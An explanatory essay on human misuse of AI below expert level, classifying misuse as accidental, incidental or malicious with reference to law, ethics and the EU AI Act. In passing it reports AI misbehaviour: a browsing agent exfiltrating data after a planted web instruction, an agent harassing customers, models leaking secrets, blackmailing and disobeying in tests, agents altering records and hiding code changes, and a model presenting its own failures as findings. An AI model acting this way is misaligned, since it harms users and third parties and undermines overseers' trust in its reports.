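# Human misuse of AI below expert level: accidental, incidental and malicious

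## Capability levels and the claim about human action

Misuse of artificial intelligence (AI) is use by people that leads to harm. A fraudster clones a relative's voice to ask for money. A news site installs a recommendation system to keep readers on the page, and it succeeds by showing them angrier and angrier stories. An office worker gives an AI assistant permission to tidy the wrong folder and loses a year of records. In each case, the harm results from something a person did. In a malfunction, by contrast, a system fails or acts harmfully even though people used it properly.

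It matters in practice how much of the danger comes from people and how much from the AI system, because laws and user training do little about a defective system, and a more accurate system doesn't stop a fraudster. In *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024) suggested that below a certain level of AI ability, people's actions are probably the larger source of risk, through misuse that may be accidental (a mistake by the user), incidental (a side effect of a use that works) or malicious (harm the user intends). They gave this idea one sentence, which is hard to interpret without the scale set out in the rest of the paper. The scale measures progress towards artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which they describe as a system at least as capable as a human at most tasks.

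### The capability scale

Morris and colleagues rate a system on performance, which is how well it does a task compared with people, and on generality, which is the range of tasks it can do at that level. A narrow system handles a clearly limited task or set of tasks, while a general system handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

| Level | Threshold | Narrow examples | General examples |
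|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator software | people doing small online jobs through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, detectors of abusive comments | not yet achieved |
| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile | the grammar checker Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | not yet achieved |
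| 4: Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | the chess computer Deep Blue, the Go program AlphaGo | not yet achieved |
| 5: Superhuman | better than all humans | the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold, the chess program Stockfish | not yet achieved |

The percentiles compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill, so its English writing is rated against that of people who are literate and fluent in English. A general system's level is the one it reaches on most cognitive tasks, though it may do much better on a few. Morris and colleagues therefore rated ChatGPT and its rivals only as Emerging in September 2023. Those chatbots wrote short essays and simple code at a Competent level, but they were weaker at mathematics and getting facts right.

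Morris and colleagues do not define "most". They do not list the tasks, propose a test or set the share of tasks a system must pass, though they expect that share to be very high and probably below 100%. They rate what a system can do, whether or not anyone has deployed it. They rated DALL-E 2 as Expert on that basis, but thought it might be only Competent in practice because most people could not write the prompts that produce its best images.

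### The autonomy scale

Morris and colleagues use a separate scale for how much of a task the AI carries out without human direction. Both scales have an "Expert" level, but on this one it describes a role in the work, not performance at the 90th percentile.

| Autonomy level | Division of work | Capability likely to make it workable | Example risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | human does everything | none | those that exist already |
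| 1: Tool | human controls the task, AI automates routine parts | Competent narrow AI | loss of skills, disruption of established industries |
| 2: Consultant | AI takes a substantial role, but only on request | Expert narrow AI, Emerging AGI | over-trust, radicalisation, targeted manipulation |
| 3: Collaborator | human and AI work as equals | Expert narrow AI, Competent AGI | treating the AI as a person, rapid social change |
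| 4: Expert | AI leads, human guides or does sub-tasks | Expert AGI | mass job displacement, widespread ennui, decline of human exceptionalism |
| 5: Agent | AI is fully autonomous | Exceptional AGI, superintelligence | misalignment, concentration of power |

At the Tool, Consultant and Collaborator steps, many of these risks depend on what people believe about a system or what they use it for. Misalignment, where a system pursues goals its makers or users did not intend, is a risk only at the top step.

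More capable AI systems tend to have more autonomy, but capability does not determine how much they get. In Morris and colleagues' terms, a level of autonomy is "unlocked" once a system is capable enough that people can probably deploy it successfully at that level, and designers and users then choose among the unlocked levels. Morris and colleagues point out that even when fully self-driving cars are common, people will have reasons to drive by hand, such as teaching a learner, examining a driver, or getting through weather that defeats the sensors. People can also choose a level that has not been unlocked, as when a company gives a weak system a job that calls for a strong one.

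*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) treats autonomy, generality, the complexity of a system's goals and its power to affect its surroundings as four separate dimensions. An AI financial adviser that recommends trades differs greatly from one that executes trades worth millions of dollars, but the same model could underlie both if people connected it to different tools. A risk rating based only on the model therefore misses much of the risk.

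Morris and colleagues reserve the word "agent" for full autonomy, which they list as not yet unlocked, but companies now sell many products under that name. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no standard definition. OpenAI writes of "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic emphasizes that the model directs its own steps and tool use. In the everyday sense, an agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions such as running code or sending email. Many such products work on a person's instructions and within a person's permissions, which puts them nearer the middle of the autonomy scale than the top.

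### What the claim covers

Morris and colleagues write that below Expert AGI, "risks likely stem more from human actions". They present this as a judgement with the word "likely", offer no data for it, and call for a fuller analysis of the risks at each level. Their use of "more" allows for other causes, and they mention the risk that Emerging and Competent AGI will carry out tasks incorrectly.

The natural reading of this claim is that, below expert level, human actions contribute more of the risk than the systems do. But it could also mean only that human actions matter more there than at higher levels, which could be true even if malfunction caused most of the harm. The stronger reading is the one worth testing because it affects where safeguards should go. Morris and colleagues give misuse as an example of risky human action, so other conduct, such as a developer releasing a product too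 early, might also count. They do not say whether "risks" refers to how often harm happens or how bad it is.

"Below expert level" also includes many narrow systems that outperform every human expert at their one task. Expert AGI is a level for general systems, and Morris and colleagues place every narrow system below it, however good. The claim therefore covers AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's structure from its sequence better than the world's top scientists can, and chess programs that no human can beat.

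Morris and colleagues expect a different mix of risks from the Expert level up. Expert AGI should get fewer tasks wrong, but it is also likely to disrupt the economy and cause job losses as more industries find that AI can replace human labour. Most fears of catastrophe concern the Exceptional and Superhuman levels, where a system that outperforms its operators might deceive them to reach a badly specified goal. Relations between states may also suffer if progress between levels outpaces diplomacy. Morris and colleagues include misuse among the risks that grow as systems advance.

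### Where the systems of late 2026 fall

The September 2025 revision of the paper by Morris and colleagues still lists Competent AGI as "not yet achieved". This is weak evidence even about AI in 2025, because the ratings in the accompanying discussion are still for the chatbots of September 2023.

Executives have since made much stronger claims. After OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither of them gave a definition or a test. Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that the term once belonged to technical papers and that its meaning has slipped. Test scores do not settle whether AGI has arrived either. GPT-6 Astra scored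 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, with the testers' standard software around it, and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests.

Mollick (2026), who had early access to Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2, places it more carefully in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, judging that it "almost" matches most human experts at most intellectual work possible on a computer. That bar is probably at or somewhat above Competent AGI, depending on how select a group "experts" is. Asked to rebuild a notoriously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941, the model produced a website that Mollick thought would have taken people months, and checks found no major errors. But the first version was accurate and joyless, and the next attempt was a children's game. The model corrected each fault within minutes, but only after being told about it.

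Measurements show a similar split, with judgement lagging behind some other capabilities. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports results from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and rates each task's difficulty by how long human testers took to finish it. In METR's original data, the length of task that leading models could complete doubled every four months. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update found some capabilities still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

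The trend is more reliable than the exact task lengths. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to include uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error could shift the task lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Models also seem to handle shorter tasks in ordinary work than their benchmark scores suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared task lengths extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures OpenAI and Google had published about their own internal use. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolations were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google.

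Epoch AI, a research group, tested models on its own staff's work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, graded the output by the standards they apply to employees, where 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a length limit so low that 22% of its runs returned no answer, then presented the failures as an important finding about the models under test. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried the newer models in November and found that none met the employee standard.

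These results are less damning than they sound, because a model can fall short of a specialised research group's staff and still do better than the median skilled adult. Hong and colleagues had also removed a basic charting task from the set because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, so the remaining tasks lean towards what models still do badly. The best public models of late 2026 can fairly be rated Competent AGI, with Expert performance or better across a large body of work whose answers someone can check. There is no agreed list of cognitive tasks, so the scale cannot be used to determine whether that work amounts to "most cognitive tasks".

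### What stays below the line

Even if the strongest models have passed expert level, the claim about human action would still cover much of the AI that people use, including every narrow system, such as image generators, recommendation systems and translation apps.

It would also cover many of the cheaper general models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents one model for the hardest projects and a more economical one, Sol, for everyday work. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) observe in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that Fable 5.2 is already too expensive to be worth using for many tasks. Cheap models can still be capable. OpenAI reports that both of its new models give better results on demanding tasks while generating less text, so customers get more done within the same usage limits. As a given ability gets cheaper, people with small budgets can use it, including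 for harm, on a scale that only well-funded users could afford before.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run outside the developer's control, lag behind the leading models. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open-weight model scores about as well in cybersecurity as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. If the gap holds, open-weight models will reach any given capability level some months after the leading models do, and their developers will not be able to withdraw them.

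A single model's ability also varies between tasks. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) reports that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch AI's index for mathematics, while its 164 for software engineering trailed Fable 5.1's 167. These scores are all very strong, and the gap in ability is wider between work that can be checked and work that calls for judgement. A model can be expert at a calculation but unreliable at judging whether it was worth doing. The claim therefore makes more sense when applied to a model at a particular task than to the model as a whole. Morris and colleagues saw a danger in the order in which systems acquire skills. A system that gains strong knowledge of chemical engineering before strong ethical reasoning could give expert help to someone it ought to refuse.

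## How accidental, incidental and malicious misuse differ

Morris and colleagues mention accidental, incidental and malicious misuse in a parenthesis but don't define them. In everyday English, "accidental" and "incidental" overlap, because people call many unwanted side effects accidents. Counting cases or matching safeguards to them requires more precise definitions.

### A test with two questions

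Misuse is malicious if the person aims to cause harm, either for its own sake or as a means to something else. The person need not feel spite. A fraudster who clones the voice of a victim's relative may feel no ill will towards the victim, but the plan succeeds only if the victim loses money.

When a person did not aim at the harm, the misuse is incidental if the use achieved what they wanted and the harm was a side effect, whether or not they foresaw it. For example, a news site whose recommendation system favours angry stories does succeed in keeping its readers longer. The misuse is accidental if the use failed because the person asked for, permitted or believed the wrong thing, as when an office worker who wanted tidier files let an assistant tidy the wrong folder and lost a year of records.

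"What they wanted" has to mean the particular result the person used the system to get, such as a tidy folder or an accurate summary. Nearly everyone also wants to avoid doing harm, and if that wish counted, no use with a harmful side effect would achieve what the person wanted, so nothing would qualify as incidental. Most people also want to save time, and if that counted, quick but botched work would be a success.

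Neither question arises in a malfunction, where the person used the system properly (within its instructions and with ordinary care). Some events combine malfunction with misuse. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes the grounding of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. The crew's continued trust in the system was accidental misuse.

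The test applies to one person's part in an event, not to the event as a whole. In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) give the example of a browsing agent that encounters an instruction planted on a web page and starts sending out private data. Whoever planted the instruction acted maliciously, while the person who deployed the agent did not, but may have given it more access than the job needed. Chocron and colleagues separate intentional from unintentional harm by the deployer's intent alone, and they point out that intent doesn't determine how severe the harm is or whether the deployer is responsible for it. Classifying misuse as accidental, incidental or malicious doesn't determine these either. For example, a popular product's side effects can easily do more damage than a petty fraud.

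"Misuse" is an odd word for some incidental cases, since the news site may run its recommendation system exactly as the seller intended. But the harm comes from a decision about what to use the system for, and a system better at holding readers' attention might cause more harm.

### What Google DeepMind counts as misuse

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a later Google DeepMind paper, defines misuse much more narrowly, as a user intentionally using an AI system to cause harm against the developer's intent. It calls a harmful output a "mistake" if the AI did not know it would lead to harm that the developer didn't intend, and if the user "did not ask for or intend" that harm. One example is a system that failed to recognise sarcasm and suggested adding glue to pizza to make the cheese stick. The scheme has no category for mistakes made by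 people rather than by the AI.

The office worker's lost records could count as either an AI mistake or accidental misuse. Shah and colleagues treat harm as an AI mistake when it depends on context that the AI lacked, such as when a system jokes about death without knowing that the user is at a funeral. The assistant did not know that the folder mattered, so the loss is probably the AI's mistake by their definition. By the two-question test, it is accidental misuse because the worker gave permission for the wrong folder. Treating the loss as an AI mistake suggests building an assistant that can tell records from clutter, while treating it as misuse suggests backups and narrower permissions.

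Much incidental misuse would fall under what Shah and colleagues call structural risk, which covers unintended harm that develops over a long period. They don't present their areas of risk as a complete classification, and they say the areas overlap. They focus on harm severe enough to hurt humanity as a whole. They think mistakes alone are unlikely to cause it, because testing and other ordinary safety engineering already make severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely.

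Because their definition requires misuse to go against the developer's intent, someone who buys an app built for making sexual fakes of real people and uses it for that purpose would not count as misusing it. François, Péran and colleagues (2025), in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, handle such products better by considering the builder's intentions as well as the user's. They compare a system designed for harm to a weapon, and a general-purpose system to a hammer, which people can use as a weapon or cause damage with by being careless. Under the two-question test, which ignores the developer's wishes, the app's buyer and its maker can both count as malicious misusers.

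Other risk specialists use "misuse" more broadly. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (2022) applies "misuse case" to any way an attacker or an ordinary user could misuse a system, on purpose or by accident, but notes that some sources reserve the term for particular intentions. The broad meaning is practical for a team testing software before release, because the same weakness may allow misuse by both a criminal and a careless customer.

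### Over-reliance, slips and violations

Researchers who study how people work with machines gave "misuse" a different meaning long before chatbots. In a 1997 paper on automation, Parasuraman and Riley use it for over-reliance, where people trust a machine so much that they stop monitoring it properly or let it bias their decisions. They use "disuse" for neglecting automation that would help, often because of false alarms. If a dangerous condition is rare, even a good detector can produce more false alarms than true ones, and people learn to ignore it. They use "abuse" for designers and managers automating a function without due regard for how it affects the people who have to work with it.

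None of Parasuraman and Riley's terms (misuse, disuse and abuse) involves ill will, and a fraudster who uses a cloned voice is not misusing automation in their sense. Misuse as they define it is one form of accidental misuse. What they call abuse is often incidental misuse, as when a manager automates a job to cut costs and succeeds, but the remaining staff get worse at catching errors. Disuse matches none of the three kinds of misuse, because the harm comes from leaving a system unused.

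The psychologist James Reason came closer to the second question of the test. His 1990 definition, reproduced in Agility Visual's *What is human error?*, counts as error any planned activity that "fails to achieve its intended outcomes" for reasons other than chance. The exception for chance is useful for AI too, because it rules out misuse when someone makes a sensible request, the system handles it properly and a freak event makes the result harmful.

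Reason's vocabulary of slips, mistakes and violations is now common in industrial safety. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes a slip as an unintended action during a familiar task, such as pressing the wrong button. It calls a forgotten step a lapse. In a mistake, the person does what they meant to do but wrongly believes it is correct. A violation is deliberately breaking a rule, usually to get the job done efficiently and only rarely to sabotage it.

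Slips and lapses, mistakes, and violations need different remedies. Training can't eliminate slips and lapses, such as pasting a question into the wrong chat window, because people make them in tasks they know well enough to do without thinking. Better design can make them rarer and less damaging. Training does help with mistakes, such as thinking that a chatbot looks up every answer in a database. To stop violations, such as skipping a compulsory human review, managers need to find out why people break the rule. The rule may be unworkable. Skipping the review leads to incidental misuse if the shortcut produces what the employee wanted and harms someone else, and to accidental misuse if the work turns out to be wrong.

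### Intention in law and ethics

Criminal lawyers divide states of mind more finely than the two-question test does. The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a template for US states, has four levels. A person acts purposely if they aim to cause the harm, and knowingly if they are practically certain it will follow. A reckless person is aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and takes it anyway. A negligent person is unaware of such a risk but should have noticed it.

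Purpose corresponds closely to malicious misuse. The other three levels don't match the remaining kinds of misuse, because they depend on what the person knew, while accidental and incidental misuse differ in whether the use worked. Suppose a company sells a companion chatbot for the subscription income, practically certain that it will make some lonely customers more isolated. The harm is incidental, but the company has caused it knowingly, and for many crimes knowledge is enough for guilt. English courts go further and allow a jury to find that a defendant intended a result if it was virtually certain and the defendant knew that.

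The test's first question draws more on moral philosophy, particularly the doctrine of double effect, which philosophers usually trace to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence. In its usual form, the doctrine permits an act with a bad effect only if the act is not wrong in itself, the person does not intend the bad effect, the bad effect is not the means to the good one, and the good is important enough to justify the bad. In the standard illustration, one wartime bomber kills civilians to break the enemy's morale, while another attacks a munitions factory and foresees that the same number of civilians will die nearby. The doctrine can permit only the attack on the factory.

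The two-question test uses the distinction between a means and a side effect from the doctrine of double effect, but calling a harm incidental under the test does not excuse it. Even the doctrine permits a foreseen side effect only when there is a good enough reason for causing it.

A well-known objection is that people can describe their intentions in a way that leaves out the harm. The bomber who wants to break morale could say he only needs the civilians to seem dead until the war ends, so their actual deaths are a side effect. Most people find this absurd, but philosophers have struggled to say how close an effect must be to the plan before it counts as intended. For AI misuse, a practical check is whether the plan would still have worked without the harm. A voice-cloning fraud fails if the victim keeps the money, but a company's plan to sell companion chatbots would work just as well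 if no customer became isolated.

AI complicates this because a system may find a means its user never considered. Chocron and colleagues describe a customer-retention agent told to reduce cancellations. It finds that making customers feel guilty works, and escalates to harassment. The operator gets fewer cancellations but did not aim to distress anyone, so the misuse is incidental. If the operator reads the messages, sees why they work and leaves the agent running for that reason, the customers' distress becomes the operator's own means and the misuse becomes malicious. The same is true of the news site once its editors know that anger keeps readers on the page and rely on it.

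### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act defines misuse in relation to the use the provider intended. A provider is, roughly, whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under their own name. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use the provider intends, as set out in the instructions, sales and promotional material, and technical documentation. It defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside that purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems.

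Advertising helps to define a system's intended purpose, so a provider that promotes a chatbot for legal research would struggle to dismiss that use as misuse, even if the manual rules it out. Providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, must assess the risks of foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. If a developer can predict that busy recruiters will accept a tool's rankings without reading the applications, the developer has to plan for that error, even though the recruiters make it.

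The definition doesn't depend on motive, so it can cover both predictable mistakes and predictable fraud. It also leaves out much incidental misuse, because a use that matches the intended purpose is not misuse under the Act, however much harm it does.

A customer who uses an AI system for something other than its intended purpose may take on new regulatory duties. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* gives a hypothetical example in which Microsoft forbids customers to use its assistant Copilot to filter job applications, but someone at a company does so anyway. This changes the system's intended purpose for the company, which could become the provider of a high-risk system without realising it.

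A ban that EU legislators added in 2026 considers both foreseeability and purpose. It covers AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. According to the recitals of the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a provider breaks the ban by marketing a system intended for such material. A provider also breaks it if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacks reasonable safeguards, including safeguards against foreseeable misuse. A user breaks it only by using a system for the purpose of making the material, so a user who generates it by accident is not in breach, though the provider may still be.

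### Classifications by cause

Several classifications of AI risk also sort harms by who or what caused them. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) describes a common division into misuse, where people use AI unethically, and accidents, where a system behaves in unintended ways. Because "accident" here refers to the system's behaviour, a user's mistake doesn't clearly fit either category. Dafoe later co-wrote both Google DeepMind papers, including the one that mentions "accidental" misuse.

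Zwetsloot and Dafoe think this division focuses too narrowly on the causes closest to the harm. They add a structural perspective, which covers how technology changes people's incentives and how incentives shape technology. Their main example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators found that it had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched that brake off. They feared that oversensitive braking would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. By the two-question test, this looks like incidental misuse, because the engineers did not intend a death and switching off the brake did prevent unwanted stops. But the test does not account for the pressure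 on them, and other engineers in their place might have done the same.

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, classify harms to whole societies by accountability, meaning whose actions led to the harm, whether those people formed a unified group, and whether they acted deliberately. These people are mainly the technology's creators rather than its users, but the two-question test applies to creators too.

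| Type of harm | What the creators expected or intended | Nearest kind of misuse by the creators |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion of responsibility | no single group is accountable | none |
| Bigger than expected | no major effect on society | accidental for a laboratory leak, incidental for a surprisingly addictive product |
| Worse than expected | a major effect, but no substantial risk | incidental if the product otherwise works |
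| Wilful indifference | harm as a side effect of seeking profit or influence | incidental and foreseen |
| Criminal weaponisation | harm, by people outside government | malicious |
| State weaponisation | harm, by a state | malicious |

The top row covers events such as the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and briefly cut the value of the US stock market by more than $1 trillion. This could have happened even if each company used its own algorithm properly and no algorithm malfunctioned. Wilful indifference is a useful category because it separates people who knew about a side effect from people who did not, while "incidental" covers both.

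*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), a project based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, collected 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks and coded each by entity (human, AI or other), intent and timing (before or after deployment). Intentional human action after deployment accounted for 18% of the risks, unintentional human action after deployment for 4%, and unintentional behaviour by AI systems after deployment for 14%.

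These figures measure which risks the frameworks list, not how often harm occurs. They suggest that well-meaning users who cause harm have received much less attention than criminals or faulty systems. Slattery and colleagues' categories don't exactly match the three kinds of misuse. They call a risk intentional if it is an "expected outcome from pursuing a goal", so a side effect that a company foresaw and accepted could qualify. Their unintentional category could include both accidental misuse and side effects that nobody foresaw.

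### Four hard cases

Suppose a lawyer asks a chatbot for precedents, sees a warning that it may invent them, and files the results unchecked, and some of the cases do not exist. Courts have punished real lawyers for this. The misuse is accidental because the lawyer wanted a sound filing and did not get one. The warning affects how much the lawyer is to blame, but not the category. Parasuraman and Riley would call this misuse in their own sense of the word, and Reason would call it a violation if the firm requires lawyers to check citations. In legal terms, the lawyer was reckless if they took in the warning, and perhaps only negligent if they clicked past it. If the lawyer only wanted to file something before a deadline and didn't care whether it was accurate, they got what they wanted, and the harm to the court and the client was incidental. The misuse was malicious if the lawyer knew the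 cases were false and hoped the judge would not notice, because they were using deception as a means.

Suppose an employee pastes confidential plans into a public chatbot and gets an excellent summary. This is incidental misuse, because the tool did what the employee wanted and the exposure of the plans was a side effect. It is still incidental if the employee wrongly believed that the service kept no data, although false beliefs like this usually lead to accidental misuse, and better information could have prevented the exposure. If the employee knew that company rules forbade sharing the plans this way, HSE's advice on violations applies, and the company should find out whether it had given staff any approved way to do the job.

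A pupil uses an app to make a sexual fake of a classmate and shares it "as a joke". The pupil may sincerely say they meant no harm, but the joke depends on humiliating the classmate. The harm is therefore a means to the pupil's end, and the misuse is malicious. If the pupil shows the image to nobody, humiliation is no longer part of the plan. The recitals to the 2026 amendment still give a reason to call the misuse malicious, because they describe such material as sexual violence and abuse in its own right. On that view, making the image is itself the harm, and the pupil made it on purpose. Slattery and colleagues likewise list creating humiliating or sexual imagery under malicious actors and misuse.

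The AI Act's ban on use may still not apply to the pupil, because the Act's definition of a user with duties excludes people engaged in personal, non-professional activity (reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*). The app's provider would still have to comply, and the ban does not prevent prosecution of the pupil under criminal law.

Suppose an activist publishes a realistic fake video of a minister admitting to a policy that the activist sincerely believes is real, and does not disclose that AI made it. The activist wants to inform the public, but the video works only if viewers believe that the minister spoke those words. If deceiving people about that is a harm, the activist has used harm as a means and the misuse is malicious, though many people will find that word too strong for someone with public-spirited motives. If the video was instead satire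 that the activist expected everyone to recognise, but many people believed it, the satire failed and the misuse is accidental. If the intended audience got the joke and strangers who saw it later did not, the misuse is incidental.

The test is weakest on recklessness because it ignores what the user knew about the risk. Two pharmacy managers might put the same chatbot in charge of customers' questions about medicines, both knowing that it sometimes gets doses wrong. If one wants shorter phone queues and gets them, a customer's injury from a wrong dose counts as incidental misuse. If the other wants reliable answers at night and doesn't get them, the same injury counts as accidental. A third manager who honestly misread the product description and thought the chatbot suitable for medical advice would also belong in the accidental group, along with the second, who knew about the errors.

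One could add a fourth kind, reckless misuse, but it would overlap with both the accidental and incidental kinds. Recording separately whether the person knew about the risk is simpler, and it keeps the information that matters most for blame. Both aim and knowledge can be hard to establish. François and colleagues point out that a user's intent is hard to discern and may shift over time. An investigator can still look at what the person asked the system to do, which warnings they saw, and whether they carried on after the first complaint.

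## Why risk below expert level might come mainly from people

Morris and colleagues don't argue for their claim that people's actions account for more of the risk below Expert AGI. What they write about autonomy suggests how an argument could go. A reconstruction of it needs four premises:

- Weaker systems mostly act only when a person calls on them.
- They can't carry out a long harmful plan alone.
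- Their errors do harm mainly when a person accepts them or puts them into effect.
- They add to a person's power but supply no aims of their own.

If all of these are true, a human act usually decides whether a weak system does any harm. A translation app fits this argument well, though many other weak systems fit it less well. Suppose the app's translation of a menu wrongly indicates that a dish is safe for a tourist with a nut allergy. The app did nothing until the tourist pointed a phone at the menu, and it does nothing more after translating. The error is harmless unless the tourist eats the dish, and the app has no goal that the tourist's illness would serve.

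### Acting only when someone asks

Morris and colleagues describe a Consultant step on their autonomy scale, where an AI takes a substantial role "only when invoked by a human", and they expect Emerging AGI to be good enough for that step. This describes how people tend to use weak systems, but people can still give a weak system more freedom. One of the paper's examples, a recommendation system that supplies most of a person's entertainment, fits the description only loosely, because the person opens the app once and the system then makes hundreds of choices that nobody requested.

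Automated trading shows how much freedom people will give a very simple program. On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital started using new software to split up customers' orders and send them to stock exchanges. According to a 2013 order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, a technician had failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers. That server still held a function Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused the setting that switched the old function on. The old function kept sending out orders because the part that tracked when a customer's order was complete no longer worked. In 45 minutes, it sent more than four million orders while trying to fill 212 from customers, and Knight lost over $460 million.

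Knight's program could only route orders by fixed rules, which puts it near the bottom of the capability scale. People had requested only 212 of the trades that resulted.

General-purpose models are gaining the same kind of freedom. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) examined 177,436 tools that developers published for AI agents between November 2024 and February 2026. All of them use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to other software. Stein sorted the tools by whether they help an agent read data, analyse data, or change something, such as by editing a file or sending an email. Tools for changing things rose from 27% to 65% of use. Most of the growth came from general tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer.

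These figures are based on downloads, so they don't show what agents did with the tools. Software development accounts for 90% of the downloads, and most of the tools for taking action support work of medium importance. Financial transactions are an exception, with high stakes and fast growth.

Tools determine what an agent can affect, but Stein points out that they don't determine how often it stops to ask for the user's input. That depends on how people configure it. Voice assistants such as Alexa and Siri do so at most steps, while users can set up a coding agent to take many steps after a single instruction. The premise that weak systems act only when a person calls on them described most chatbots in 2023 fairly well, but it is less accurate for agents built on models of the same ability.

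### Harm without a long plan

A system that can't follow a long plan is much less likely to cause some kinds of disaster. To cause a catastrophe on purpose, a system would probably have to pursue the same goal through many steps without anyone noticing. In a 2025 risk report, Anthropic argued that its best models of that summer posed no significant risk of "sabotage", meaning autonomous actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The report left out threats in which people's intentional harmful actions play a central part. The report is a developer's judgement of its own products, but it supports Morris and colleagues on the kinds of disaster that depend most on long plans.

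This protection won't last if models keep improving, because the length of task that the leading ones can complete has been doubling every few months. It also does little against ordinary harm, which seldom needs a plan. Each of Knight's unwanted orders took a fraction of a second, and the damage came from repetition. Paying the wrong account or deleting a database takes one step. How bad such an error is depends largely on whether anyone can reverse it, which depends more on the tool than on the model. Stein gives the example of tools that transfer cryptocurrency, which can cause immediate and permanent losses.

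### Errors that nobody has to accept

A chatbot's wrong answer does no harm until someone believes it. The same is true of an agent that can only read and analyse, since it can mislead its user but can't act on its conclusions. Once a system has tools that change things, its errors can take effect before anyone has seen them.

People were present throughout the Knight failure. Before the market opened, the firm's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. Engineers later tried to stop the flood of orders by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This made things worse, because those servers then began to run the old function too.

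The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 also had a human operator on board to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the operator had been looking at a phone and failed to monitor the road. Supervising a car or a trading program is much harder than checking a chatbot's answer, because a chatbot's error usually stays on the screen if the reader does nothing, while an error by a car or a trading program does harm unless somebody notices it and steps in quickly.

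If switching on an automatic system counts as accepting its errors in advance, the premise is true of every system that someone switches on, including a superintelligent one. Defended this way, the premise can no longer explain why human action should matter more below expert level.

### Aims and means

The idea that weak systems have no aims of their own is harder to assess, because models sometimes act against instructions. In 2025, Anthropic tested models in invented workplace scenarios and found that they leaked secrets or did other harm to pursue their goals, and often disobeyed direct commands not to. They misbehaved more when they said the situation was real. At the time, Anthropic had seen no evidence of this behaviour in real deployments. Its later case studies describe agents altering records, hiding a change to code and mislabelling a transcript. Anthropic also reports substantial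 progress in reducing the bad behaviour in its original blackmail tests.

The tests show that models can act on goals their users did not choose, but they are poor evidence of how often this happens, because testers design the scenarios to bring out conflict. Accidents outside the laboratory look rather different. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four occasions on which its models broke into other organisations' real systems during tests that required them to attack a simulated target. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The company scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe.

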